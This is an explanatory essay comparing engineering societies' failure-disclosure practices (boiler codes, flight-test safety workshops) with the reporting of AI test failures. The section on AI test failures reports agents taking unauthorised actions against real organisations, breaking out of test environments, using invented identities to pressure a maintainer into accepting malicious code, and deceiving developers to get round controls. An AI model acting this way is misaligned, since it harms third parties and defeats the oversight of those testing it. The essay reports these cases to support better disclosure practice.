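# Professional engineering societies and the candid disclosure of AI test failures

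## Engineering societies, AI test failures and the ways of disclosing them

An engineering society is a membership body of individual engineers that publishes technical work, sets standards and keeps a code of ethics. Britain's Institution of Civil Engineers dates from 1818 and its American counterpart from 1852. Such societies have always given much of their attention to failures, such as burst boilers, collapsed structures and aircraft lost on test flights. They have written safety codes in response to accidents, held meetings where engineers describe their own mistakes, backed confidential reporting schemes and occasionally supported members whose employers punished them for speaking up. People who test artificial intelligence (AI) systems now have serious failures to describe but no long-established society of their own where they can do so.

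A handful of societies recur in the history of failure reporting:

- ASME, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, began in 1880. It published a boiler code in 1915 that most US states and Canadian provinces later wrote into law, according to ASME's *140 Years and Counting*.
- AIAA, the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, came out of a merger of two older societies in 1963.
- The Royal Aeronautical Society is AIAA's British counterpart, and about a century older.
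- IEEE, the electrical and electronics engineers' society, is the largest technical society in the world, with over 400,000 members by the count in IEEE's *Professional Societies*.
- ACM, the Association for Computing Machinery, has been a society for computing professionals since 1947.
- The Society of Experimental Test Pilots and the Society of Flight Test Engineers serve the people who fly and instrument unproven aircraft. In November 1994 their members joined with AIAA's to form the Flight Test Safety Committee, which holds safety workshops.
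- The Institution of Civil Engineers and the Institution of Structural Engineers, both British, back a confidential scheme for reporting concerns about structures.

### Societies and the bodies people confuse them with

A trade association has companies as its members and acts for them, which changes what members will tell each other. Associations Now's *Company or Individual* (2016) quotes Liz Peuster, who moved from an accountants' society to an association of wood-flooring firms. A young accountant wants contacts and a career. A flooring contractor, Peuster observed, may not want to share good practice with a like-minded contractor nearby, because the two compete. The same applies to bad news. An engineer who explains a hard-won lesson to colleagues can earn respect that carries over to the next job, whereas a company that does so helps its competitors.

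Professional societies and trade associations are less distinct than their definitions suggest. AIAA has nearly 30,000 individual members and more than 90 corporate ones. CSRL's *Professional Societies* (2018), a polemic from an advocacy group that Ralph Nader founded, criticizes societies for often behaving as trade associations for the businesses that fund them. The charge is sweeping, but a society that needs company money, and whose members need a manager's permission to give a talk, is not fully independent of employers.

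Each US state has an engineering licensing board set up by statute, and the governor usually appoints its members. Wyoming passed the first engineering licence law in 1907. *A Primer on Engineering Licensure in the United States* (Musselman, Nelson and Phillips, 2011) describes the boards' main work as judging who is qualified for a licence and hearing complaints against licence holders. A board can take away an engineer's legal right to practise, whereas a member expelled from a professional society may go on working as before. But many states let engineers at manufacturers and utilities work without a licence, and no state can require one of federal employees. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) counts licensing exemptions of some degree in 53 US states and territories and wants them removed. People who test models inside AI companies seldom hold an engineering licence,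 and a board has no licence to revoke and no standing to help when they don't.

Regulators are government agencies with legal power over companies and their products. The US Federal Aviation Administration can refuse to certify an aircraft, while a society of aerospace engineers can only publish its doubts. A trade union bargains with an employer over pay and conditions. Once certified, it alone may negotiate for the workers it represents, as ASHA, an American association of speech and hearing professionals, explains in a comparison of unions and professional societies. A society has no such right, so an employer can ignore a letter it writes on behalf of a dismissed member.

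### What counts as an AI test failure

An AI test failure occurs when an AI system behaves dangerously or breaks its limits during a test, or when the test itself proves unsound.

One case of misbehaviour, from July 2026, involved the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with several models working as agents, acting on their own over many steps. In ten runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. One agent invented several identities and used them to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

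Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes an unsound test. Anthropic is a frontier lab, a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its testers told models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside firm that supplied the test environments. The models searched for their fictional targets, found real systems and broke into those of three organisations.

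Unsound tests can also fail without anyone being hurt. In February 2026 OpenAI, another frontier lab, stopped recommending a coding benchmark that the whole industry had used to measure progress. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives contamination as a reason: test material had entered models' training data, so a high score no longer proved much skill. Anyone relying on those scores to judge how capable a model was had an unreliable measure.

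Misbehaviour by a model often occurs alongside bad test design. AISI found that in some runs its own faulty instructions had led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could not solve the task within the intended bounds. Anthropic listed checks that it and Irregular could have made but did not. Testers who describe what a model did will therefore often have to describe a mistake that they, a colleague or a client made. That makes candour harder than if only the model were at fault.

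An AI test failure differs from an "AI incident", the term that laws and databases use. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compared definitions of the term and found that most of those written for policy, including the one in the EU's AI Act, require harm to have already happened. Such definitions leave out near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, and failures caught in testing are very often near misses. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, does cover some cases before any harm occurs, such as a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, but it excludes deception that occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it. The exclusion may be reasonable, since a test that provokes bad behaviour has worked as intended, but it exempts some of the most informative test results from the duty to report. Sidhu and colleagues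 also found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI, though such systems are routine in older hazardous industries.

The first people to learn of a test failure are usually those who can read the logs. At AISI, the institute's own security team noticed odd traffic leaving a test machine. Anthropic's staff found its incidents in late July by reviewing 141,006 test runs, although the earliest incident dated from April. They began the review after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's incidents affected three organisations, and the two it had managed to reach had detected nothing. Sometimes failures occur during tests run by outside organisations. In August 2026 OpenAI reported on failures during evaluations of its models by Irregular and others.

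Everyone else depends on these insiders. Developers know what safety problems came up during development and how their models did on internal tests, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that much of this stays undisclosed. For systems that a company uses only in-house, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that regulators cannot independently establish even which systems exist. The insiders don't see everything either, and some failures are presumably recorded in logs that no one has read. According to *Deviant Machines* (2026), a study of how AI systems break rules, OpenAI's monitors covered 20 percent of samples in the training or test runs behind two of its reported cases.

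### Four ways of disclosing a failure

The most straightforward way to disclose a failure is to publish a report. Anyone can read it, including rivals, journalists and lawyers, but readers learn only what the publisher chooses to include. Anthropic, for instance, promised a lightly redacted transcript from one of its incidents and withheld the rest to protect the organisations involved. Because the publishing organisation bears most of the risk, in lawsuits and lost customers, it decides whether to publish, rather than the engineer who found the problem. *Deviant Machines* objects that nobody can judge AI misbehaviour from the cases developers choose to reveal. It singles out AISI's report for giving a denominator, since ten bad runs out of 122 means something quite different from ten out of a million. Anthropic also gave a denominator. Laws in California and the EU now require developers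 to report the most serious incidents, but to an authority rather than the public.

Flight testers have long used a narrower route, in which a speaker describes a failure to peers who have first accepted a disclosure agreement limiting how they may use what they hear. The terms that accompany a talk by Canclini, *Navigating the Evolving Landscape of Flight Test Safety*, apply to every presentation at the Flight Test Safety Committee's workshops. Listeners must treat the material as background rather than a corporate release, contact the presenters before reusing it, and do their utmost to protect the reputations of speakers and their organisations. No press release or article may draw on it without the authors' written consent. The audience gets technical detail that a company's press office would never release, and can question the speaker afterwards, but the public gets nothing directly.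 The speaker and the speaker's employer bear the risk and have to trust the audience, because the penalty for a breach is exclusion from future workshops and from the recordings, which matters a great deal to a test pilot but little to a reporter. Rivals and regulators may also be listening, and an official of the Federal Aviation Administration spoke at the same workshop as Canclini.

In confidential reporting, an engineer reports a failure to an intermediary, who knows the engineer's identity and can call back with questions but does not reveal the name. The intermediary removes details that would identify the person or organisation behind the report, a step known as de-identification, and then circulates the lesson. Some schemes also offer full or partial immunity, a promise not to penalise the reporter for what the report contains. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025)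 cites limited immunity of this kind in American aviation, meant to encourage people to come forward. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, May 2026) proposed a de-identified channel for AI so that engineers could share details of failures without fear of repercussion.

Someone may still work out who made the report. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI, calls anonymising and pooling such data "an eminently solvable engineering problem". That may be right for ordinary business software, but it looks optimistic for frontier labs, because there are few of them, their models differ in recognisable ways, and the team that ran a particular test may number five people. A company can also use an intermediary by opening its records to a reviewer who agrees to keep the findings private. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal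 Deployments?* (2026) argues that such privacy makes developers less averse to scrutiny and more open with the reviewer. However, outsiders must then take the reviewer's word.

Whistleblowing means disclosing wrongdoing or danger outside the normal chain of command, inside the organisation or beyond it. What a compliance office, regulator or newspaper learns this way depends on what one person could see, which may be the crucial fact or a misleading part of it. The whistleblower bears almost all the risk, as did the three engineers who lost their jobs in 1972 after warning about train control on BART, San Francisco's new rail system. SB 53 gives whistleblowers some protection and requires large frontier developers to run an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates on what the company has done about a disclosure. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, the law's protections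 apply to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They do not clearly cover employees in other jobs who happen to discover a problem, or testers at outside firms.

### Who pays and who benefits

The people who know most about a failure usually have the most to lose by describing it, and most of the benefit goes to others. Sean McGregor founded the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms from AI, and expected companies to contribute to it, but eight years on they largely have not. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, attributes their reluctance to liability law. A product team needs a frank account of what went wrong and why in order to fix the fault, but a court may order the company to give that account to a plaintiff's lawyer, who could use it in a lawsuit.

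McGregor's argument concerns companies, but it applies more strongly to their employees. A large company can survive a lawsuit, whereas an engineer who speaks without permission may lose a salary and a reference, and gets no share of the resulting benefits. Those benefits can be considerable. A tester at a rival lab who reads Anthropic's account can check the network settings on a similar exercise the same afternoon, at no cost, and the organisations this saves from a break-in won't know whom to thank.

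This is only a tendency. Anthropic published six days after it had identified its three incidents, and AISI said it was disclosing its own so that others could learn. Their circumstances made candour easier. AISI is a public body with no product to sell. Anthropic had to notify the affected organisations anyway, and OpenAI had already disclosed first. When a failure stays inside the company, there is no such pressure to disclose it. For those cases, McGregor advises in-house lawyers to help turn incidents into new engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. That would probably make the company's own products safer, but every other lab would have to discover the same fault for itself.

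Engineering societies have worked on this imbalance for well over a century. They have offered speakers an audience that agrees not to use their accounts against them, and people who report failures an intermediary who keeps their names confidential. They have never had a regulator's power to demand answers. Employers can forbid people who test AI systems to talk, and governments can classify what those testers know. Which of the societies' methods could work under these constraints, and how much would still require laws and inspectors?

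## How accident records became safety codes

ASME's boiler code is the best-known case of an engineering society writing safety rules in response to accidents. The process took decades, and insurers, state governments and inspectors did much of the work.

### Finding out why boilers exploded

Edward Marten, chief engineer of a boiler insurance company in the English Midlands, wanted to base his opinions on facts and found correct records of explosions very hard to get. Following the example of an earlier investigation by the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia, he collected all he could, and in 1866 he presented a list of 1,046 explosions to the Institution of Mechanical Engineers, a British society. They had killed 4,076 people. Marten, in *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions*, sorted them by cause:

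| Cause | Explosions |
|---|---|
| Worn-out or corroded boilers | 145 |
| Excess pressure, for example from wedged safety valves | 137 |
| Faulty construction or fittings, or neglected repairs | 125 |
| Collapse of internal tubes, usually because they were too weak | 119 |
| Shortage of water, scale on the plates, or bad setting | 114 |
| Outside causes such as lightning | 9 |
| Too uncertain to classify | 397 |

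Marten thought many of these causes were probably wrong, but even a rough table improved on the theories of the time. Some people believed that steam could break down into explosive gases inside a boiler. A Leicester jury accepted that explanation in 1866, although the boiler seems to have failed because a manhole had weakened its shell.

Marten wanted the Institution to store reports of explosions so that engineers could consult them as lawyers consult precedents. Private inspection associations published many records but left out place names, so nobody could identify the explosions. Marten thought this made the records much less useful, a problem that confidential schemes still have today. Yet his own book omitted the names of all works and firms. His list also missed most explosions of haystack boilers, large round vessels common at collieries. These boilers exploded often, but usually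 in isolated spots where few people were hurt.

The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, kept a record of boiler explosions in the United States. It counted 170 in 1880, with 259 people killed and 555 injured, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* gives 159 explosions for the same year. The boiler handbook *Steam* reports 198 for 1887 and a similar yearly average over the preceding decade. About 100,000 boilers were in service by 1890, so very roughly one in 500 exploded each year. Owners were also running boilers at higher pressures, with a typical pressure of 80 pounds per square inch in 1890, up from 30 in 1850.

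### From the Grover explosion to a code with legal force

ASME's first boiler code, in 1884, standardised how engineers tested boilers, but not how manufacturers built them. According to Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*, Hartford developed construction standards in 1888, and the manufacturers' trade association adopted them a year later. No state yet had a legal code for boilers.

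On 10 March 1905, an old boiler exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, while standing in for a newer one under maintenance. The boiler shot through three floors and the roof. Beams and machinery trapped workers who had survived the blast, and burning coals started fires, fed by broken gas lines. Fifty-eight people died. ASME counts 117 injured. Fitch's 1916 paper for actuaries, *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, gives 175, but that figure includes the dead, so the two agree.

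Massachusetts responded with a five-man Board of Boiler Rules, which published its rules in 1908. *The True Harnessing of Steam* credits ASME with assembling the board, but ASME's anniversary history credits the state, which is more plausible because the board's job was to write state law. Boilers still exploded after that, even in Massachusetts. In December 1910, one at an ice company near Pittsfield killed 17 people, according to U.S. Deadly Events' *1910 — Dec 29, Boiler explosion, Morewood Lake Ice Company*. Ohio passed its own boiler law after a May 1910 accident, described in Farm Collector, in which three boilers exploded together at a Canton tin-plate works and killed at least fifteen people.

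Separate state laws created a new problem for manufacturers selling across the country, who had to satisfy all of them. Brennan quotes a campaigner for uniform laws who reported seeing a boiler with 22 stamps.

ASME set up its Boiler Code Committee in 1911. Invention & Technology notes that ASME's president, Edward Meier, who had proposed the code, was also president of a boiler company. John Stevens, a consulting engineer who had served on the Massachusetts board, chaired the committee. Brennan lists the other members as two professors, two boiler manufacturers, a steel producer, an insurance engineer and a mechanical engineer. The members were volunteers who between them knew how boilers were made, used and insured. The list includes nobody from a trade union, although boiler-room workers were often the first to die.

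The draft met strong opposition. Some manufacturers objected to limits on steam pressure, and several railroad managers wanted inspection requirements different from those for stationary boilers. John C. Parker, a Philadelphia engineer involved in boiler manufacturing, wrote to ASME in 1914 to protest "the propaganda for state control of boiler design". By ASME's account, he also accused the society of underhanded dealings and of trying to sabotage his company. His suspicion was plausible, since boiler makers had proposed the code and helped write it.

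ASME published the code in 1915 as the 1914 edition, a 114-page book of rules for building stationary boilers and for the pressures at which they could work. The society could not compel anyone to follow the code, but states did so by writing it into law. In 1916, the California Industrial Accident Commission's draft rules, *Tentative Boiler Safety Orders*, reprinted the whole code and required yearly internal and external inspections of most boilers. California also listed two union representatives among those involved. Other states took far longer. Alabama passed its boiler law only in 2000, according to the National Board, the inspectors' organisation.

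State officials created that organisation, the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, in 1919 so that one inspector's approval and one stamp would count in every participating state. An early leader, C. O. Myers, described it as the enforcement body of ASME's committee. By 1924 it had commissioned 338 inspectors and its stamp was on 20,000 boilers. A manufacturer could therefore no longer be the sole judge of whether it had followed the code.

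Volunteers have revised the code ever since, and ASME counts more than 800 of them at any one time. The 2001 edition had over 16,000 pages. ASME also issues Code Cases, which let manufacturers use materials or methods that the existing rules do not cover.

### How much the code achieved

Boilers became far safer, but the available accident totals do not measure the change. The National Board reported 2,686 accidents in 2000, more than fifteen times Hartford's count for 1880, according to Bulk Transporter's *Boiler, Pressure Vessel Accidents Post Increase*. The board's total, however, includes water-heating boilers and unfired pressure vessels as well as steam boilers. Causes of death are more informative. Faulty design or fabrication killed one person in 2000, and operator error or poor maintenance was the chief cause of accidents.

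Some of the improvement came before the code. The yearly number of explosions stayed roughly level through the 1880s while the number of boilers grew, so the risk per boiler was probably falling already. Steel plates had replaced wrought iron in boiler drums before 1900.

Insurers' inspections probably deserve much of the credit. Fitch reported that boiler insurers spent about half of their premium income on inspection, and in 1915 inspectors found 178,992 defects and classed 22,077 of them as dangerous. If even 1% of the dangerous defects would otherwise have caused explosions, inspectors prevented more explosions that year than Hartford had recorded in 1887. These figures come from the insurance industry, which had reason to advertise its usefulness, but insurers also had reason to find real defects because they had to pay for explosions.

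Marten's table roughly shows how the work divides between a construction code and an inspector. Of the 649 explosions with a known cause, about 38 percent came from faulty construction or collapsed tubes, which design rules address most directly. About 61 percent came from wear, excess pressure or problems such as low water, which depend heavily on how owners maintain and run a boiler. Inspection alone had limits. An *American Machinist* article reprinted by Farm Collector describes a well-made, well-kept boiler that exploded at its usual pressure and killed Patrick Shields, a Hartford inspector who had been in the room for no more than five minutes.

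The 1915 code covered only stationary boilers, and most locomotive boilers were uninsured, but the federal government inspected locomotives. Aldrich (2007), in *Running Out of Steam*, found that federal inspection sharply reduced locomotive defects through the 1920s, though at high cost, and that safety improvements stagnated after 1932. Compulsory inspection could evidently work without a society's code or an insurer.

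The case for regulation is weaker for river steamboats. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, found that a federal safety act of 1852 cut explosions dramatically at first, but that boilers had already been getting steadily safer per person-mile. They suggest that the government's work in researching boilers and sharing the results may have mattered more than its rules.

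ASME's contribution is hardest to separate from that of inspection, because inspectors need a standard to enforce and, without enforcement, the standard is only advice. The code probably helped most with design and uniformity. It gave manufacturers in different states one set of rules, and builders who followed it applied lessons from explosions they had never heard of.

### The Hydrolevel case

People who understand a safety device well enough to judge it often work for a company with money at stake. In 1971 two such people used ASME's authority against a competitor.

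McDonnell & Miller was a major maker of low-water cutoffs, which shut off a boiler's fuel when the water falls too low. Hydrolevel, a small company, sold a rival device with a time delay. James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, and Hardin, a vice president of Hartford Steam Boiler, both sat on the ASME subcommittee that interpreted the relevant part of the code. A lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court that the two men had met other McDonnell & Miller officers over dinner and discussed how to send ASME an apparently routine inquiry whose answer might help the company against Hydrolevel. Hardin, who chaired the subcommittee, then wrote the damaging interpretation, and ASME sent it out under its own name. McDonnell & Miller used it to persuade customers that Hydrolevel's device did not meet the code.

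According to Electrical Contractor, a later correction would have allowed the device, but it came too late for Hydrolevel to recover, and the company closed. Hydrolevel sued. McDonnell & Miller and Hartford settled, but ASME continued to contest the suit, arguing that it had gained nothing from the interpretation and should not be held responsible for what others did.

In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court held ASME liable under antitrust law by six votes to three. It did so because the society's volunteers had acted with apparent authority, meaning that an outsider would reasonably take their answer for ASME's own. ASME was liable even though it had not approved the scheme or profited from it. The case settled for $4.75 million after a retrial on damages.

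The same reasoning would matter to a society of AI testers. Suppose it called a firm's test environments unsound, the firm lost its customers, and the volunteer who drafted the opinion worked for a rival. The society could be liable even if its officers knew nothing of the conflict. It could sensibly require drafters to declare their interests, have someone with no stake review each opinion, and let the affected firm reply before publication. These precautions would slow the work, and AI labs already worry about competition law. But the ruling leaves societies free to issue safety judgments, provided they control who writes them.

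### Machine learning in aircraft

The closest thing to a boiler code for AI is a standard for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic control. SAE International, an engineering society for the vehicle and aerospace industries, and EUROCAE, a European body that sets standards for aviation equipment, formed a joint committee in 2019. Its members come from industry, aviation authorities and universities. The committee's draft is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States.

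Older aviation standards assume that an engineer can trace each piece of software to a written requirement. A neural network gets its behaviour from training data, and nobody can trace one of its numerical weights to a requirement in the same way. Software engineers also check how much of a program their tests have exercised, but Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can exercise every neuron in a network, so a perfect coverage score means almost nothing.

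The draft therefore adds a process for the learned component. Developers must set requirements for it, control the quality of the training data, verify the trained model, and check that it maintains its performance when moved to the aircraft's own computers. The first edition covers only models that learn from labelled examples before deployment and do not change afterwards, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). It excludes aviation's two most demanding assurance levels, where a failure could be hazardous or catastrophic, as well as information security and human factors.

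Even so, the work has been slow. SAE's first ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments to resolve. EUROCAE then invited comments from members and non-members, and the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting reports on use cases and on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, have a target of mid-2027.

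Aviation has an excellent system for investigating accidents, but these drafters could learn very little from it about failures of certified machine learning, because hardly any was flying. Regulators did not expect the first European approvals until the end of 2025. So the committee began with a gap analysis, a review of where existing standards stop working. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* sets out that analysis. The committee also borrowed ideas from guidance on autonomous systems and self-driving cars. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asked that the standard reflect experience from research and from certification projects already under way.

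One such project, in the United States, was a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, who can ignore it. Collins and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) chose it because a mistake would do little harm. The FAA wants to start with functions like this one and move to riskier ones as evidence builds up. That is a sensible way to gain experience without accidents, but an altitude adviser may not reveal much about how a more ambitious system would fail.

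The regulators also have doubts about the draft. The FAA thinks it puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on measuring the finished model, Bezzecchi and colleagues report. The agency wants evidence such as expected error and how far the output shifts when the input changes slightly. EASA's main worry is that the standard will arrive too late for its own rulemaking. Meanwhile, it has released its own proposed guidance for comment, which includes reinforcement learning and advanced automation, two areas the draft's first edition does not cover (EASA, 2026). By September 2026, EASA was moving toward requirements specific to each area of aviation, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026).

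### Writing a code for AI tests

The aviation committee has nearly finished a code without an accident record, so pooled failure records are not strictly necessary. Without them, though, drafters have little basis for deciding which precautions matter most. They also tend to exclude whatever they cannot yet judge, which would exclude most of a frontier lab's work. To deal with change, the aviation draft requires a model to stay fixed after certification, but frontier labs replace their models every few months and give them new tools in between.

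Boiler rules were easier to keep current than AI rules would be, because steam behaves as it did in 1915. Becker (2019), a boiler designer, observes in the presentation *The Test of Time* that many of the code's rules are the same as they were 50 or even 100 years ago. Detailed rules for building a frontier model could be obsolete before a committee answered the first round of comments on them.

ASME's 1884 code for boiler trials looks like a better precedent for AI testers. A similar code could require them to confirm that an isolated environment has no internet access, check that the agent can complete the task within its permitted bounds, report how many runs they made, and read the logs within days. The 2026 failures at AISI and Anthropic suggest a need for all four rules, and none depends on a particular model's design. The rules would still need revision as agents got better at escaping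 from test environments. Something like ASME's Code Cases could handle urgent changes without reopening the whole code.

Such a code could start small, with the failures that labs and institutes have already published, but expanding it would require unpublished ones. The boiler engineers had two advantages in learning about failures. Much of Marten's information on early explosions came from inquests, which officials held because someone had died, and Hartford's inspectors could examine a boiler because its owner had bought an insurance policy. An AI test failure that harms nobody leads to no inquest, and a society of testers would have no contract entitling it to see a lab's logs, so it would have to persuade the people who ran the tests to describe what went wrong.

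## Closed meetings where flight testers present their own failures

For about thirty years, flight testers have been persuading one another to describe failed tests, mostly at workshops that the Flight Test Safety Committee holds each May. In the early 1990s, a group of American test pilots decided that their society's annual symposium gave too little time to safety. Rod Huete, a member of the group who was then chief of safety at Edwards Air Force Base in California, tells the story in the committee's *A Historical Case Study of Why the FTSC Exists*. One member proposed a separate committee, and the society's board approved it in 1994. The flight test engineers' society ran a safety workshop in 1995 but did not plan another, so the new committee took over and held its first in 1996.

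### Who runs the committee and who pays

The board has at most twelve members, all volunteer test pilots and flight test engineers. The Flight Test Safety Committee's *Flight Test Safety Workshop Presentation Program* (2015) lists that year's board members, who came from Boeing, Airbus, Bombardier, Gulfstream, Bell and Northrop Grumman, along with two FAA officials and one from NASA. Direct competitors were therefore discussing test safety in front of the agency that certifies their aircraft. The FAA also has its own test pilots, which helps explain its place on the board. According to the Flight Test Safety Committee, the FAA's current representative, Addison Tower, looks after the safety of 65 FAA staff who fly experimental aircraft.

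The Flight Test Safety Committee has very little money. Stuart Rogerson of Textron Aviation said in the committee's *FTSW Chair Update*, recorded in May 2026, that its only income was a small surplus from the workshops. Sponsors keep the registration fee down. Volunteers are hard to replace, and Rogerson called finding a successor the hardest part of the job. Employers indirectly support nearly all of this work by sponsoring the workshops and letting their staff take part.

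A workshop usually has a tutorial, a day of talks with questions, and an awards dinner, and sometimes a tour of a local company. At one recent workshop, 153 people signed up. Most talks are not about the presenters' own failures. The Flight Test Safety Committee's *2026 FTSW Program* (2026) includes a scale for rating how pilots intervene when something goes wrong, and a Boeing talk on a custom display for flight tests. Some companies do discuss their own troubles. Bombardier presented lessons in 2008 from testing a Learjet's engines for water ingestion, and Cessna gave a talk in 2010 on spin tests of a small trainer.

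Much of the useful exchange takes place between workshops. Mark Hussey, an earlier chairman, told FlightGlobal that a question from one company often drew 14 or 15 replies from others. One company asked about an FAA rule requiring a spin parachute, which helps an aircraft recover from a spin during tests. The others replied that no such rule existed, but gave plenty of advice to fit a parachute anyway and explained how. Start-ups asked many of the questions, since they had few veterans on staff and, in Hussey's view, sometimes put their pilots under more pressure to cut corners.

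### What listeners agree to

The committee's disclosure agreement is three short paragraphs long. The committee read it aloud at the start of the 2025 workshop and also posts it on its website, where visitors accept it by continuing to a recording.

The agreement begins by warning that talks may touch on sensitive matters or reflect badly on a programme. The Flight Test Safety Committee only requests that listeners protect reputations, and the request is vague enough that it does not forbid them to tell a colleague which company made which mistake. Terry Pearce of HondaJet, who hosted the 2025 event, expressed this standard of courtesy by inviting anyone without sin to throw the first stone.

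Because listeners accept the talks as background, an engineer can offer a guess about what went wrong without the audience taking it as the company's official position. Anyone who wants to reuse a talk must first contact the speaker, who can then explain the programme behind it. Pearce said he had asked speakers for permission to use their talks inside his own company, and that they usually agreed. The committee wants lessons to spread within the industry, and this rule barely slows them. Rogerson urges attendees to write the lessons into their own procedures.

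The wording is stricter on use for publicity, which the committee "expressly forbids" without written consent. A vivid remark can be widely repeated out of context, as one about a rogue drone was after a 2023 talk to the Royal Aeronautical Society.

The committee can exclude an offender's organisation as well as the offender, which makes the threat stronger. If an engineer embarrasses a speaker from another company, all of the engineer's colleagues could lose access, so they have a reason to discourage such behaviour. The same few hundred people also meet year after year, answer one another's questions and sometimes hire one another, so losing a workshop place probably matters less than everyone knowing why. In a larger profession, an offender could find another conference where people didn't know about the offence.

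The meetings are only partly closed. At the 2025 workshop, the Flight Test Safety Committee (2025) barred the audience from recording, but it films the talks itself. It then posts those "approved for public release" (Flight Test Safety Committee, *FTSW Fort Worth Presentations*, 2026) and has added unedited transcripts of most of its recordings. Because someone has to approve each release, attendees may hear things that are never posted.

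The agreement protects speakers only from their listeners. Because it is a private understanding, it would not bind a court that wanted a speaker's testimony or slides. It grants no immunity, and an FAA official can still act on a hazard mentioned in a talk. A speaker's employer can also punish them for saying more than it had approved.

Employers have usually decided whether to release material long before the talk. Hussey said the committee's hardest task was getting companies' legal offices to agree. He argued that the information would get out anyway because testers wanted it so badly, and that withholding a company's name did little good when everyone could guess which large American manufacturer the speaker meant. The lawyers' objections were also reasonable, given the risk of lawsuits.

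### A reversed tail rotor

In spring 2016, a tester on the CH-53K, the US Marine Corps' new heavy-lift helicopter, described how he had missed a serious fault even though the evidence was in his own notes. The talk is available as the Flight Test Safety Committee's *Ch 53k Tail Rotor Polarity Fallabel*.

Before the first flight, the team had tested a complete helicopter bolted to the ground. After the first run with rotor blades fitted, engineers noticed higher loads on the tail rotor than expected. The team blamed the instruments until a strut holding the aircraft down showed matching loads. The tail rotor was responding to commands the wrong way round. On the new aircraft, the rods that tilt the tail blades are attached to the opposite edge of each blade from those on the older CH-53E, so the same command has the opposite effect. The designers had updated a document to reflect the change,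 but the update had not reached the simulator.

An acceptance test should have caught the error, but its expected results came from the same simulator. The team had also run that test before fitting the blades, when it was hard to picture which way they would turn.

The speaker then missed his own chance to find the fault. Working a late shift on a Saturday, he measured the blade angles with a digital protractor while a colleague moved the controls in the cockpit. He checked only whether the blades matched one another, and they did. The angles he wrote down proved that the tail was backwards, but nobody studied them until after the first run. He listed several causes, including an approaching milestone, a radio he could barely hear and the lack of predicted values to compare with his readings. He also admitted that, even under that pressure, he had had plenty of time to find the fault.

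This is the most impressive of the committee's published talks on failure, because the company and the Marine Corps could easily have kept quiet. Nobody was hurt, and the team was back to normal testing in nine business days. Testers elsewhere could learn from it to check whether a test and the thing it tests rely on the same assumption. The speaker thanked the programme office for authorising the talk and Sikorsky, the manufacturer, for letting him be frank. They were probably more willing to agree because things had turned out well, and two aircraft had made 45 flights by then.

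### Two crashes

Speakers who discuss a crash have less to reveal, since official investigators have usually published their findings. In April 2011, a Gulfstream G650 business jet crashed during a test at Roswell, New Mexico, killing four people. Tom Huff, Gulfstream's aviation safety manager and a member of the committee's board, spoke about it five years later. He said little about the cause and concentrated on what flight test organisations should do differently. Gulfstream, for example, had called the coast guard and other services near its test areas, put their details in a checklist for the control room, and begun rehearsing for an accident.

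Huff also explained how companies unintentionally discourage honest reports. If managers promise a pizza lunch after 14 days without a recorded injury, nobody wants to be the person whose injury cancels it. He watched for a drop in anonymous reports, which he took as a sign that people had become willing to put their names to bad news. A drop could also mean that they had stopped reporting, so the figure is useful only alongside the total number of reports.

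The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, had addressed three of its ten recommendations on the crash to the committee, asking for guidance on managing safety, running flight tests, and arranging emergency services for risky tests. When Huff spoke, the volunteers had finished an emergency checklist and a set of questions for auditing an organisation's safety management. They had not drafted the guidance on running tests, partly because they had thought the NTSB wanted a full manual, not five to ten pages. After a Bell 525 helicopter broke up on a test flight in 2016, the NTSB also asked the committee for guidance on flight recorders. It recommended that Bell share what it had learned about recorders with other manufacturers, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *NTSB Urges Recording Devices During Experimental Test Flights*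 (2018), so even in this profession investigators did not leave the sharing of lessons entirely to goodwill.

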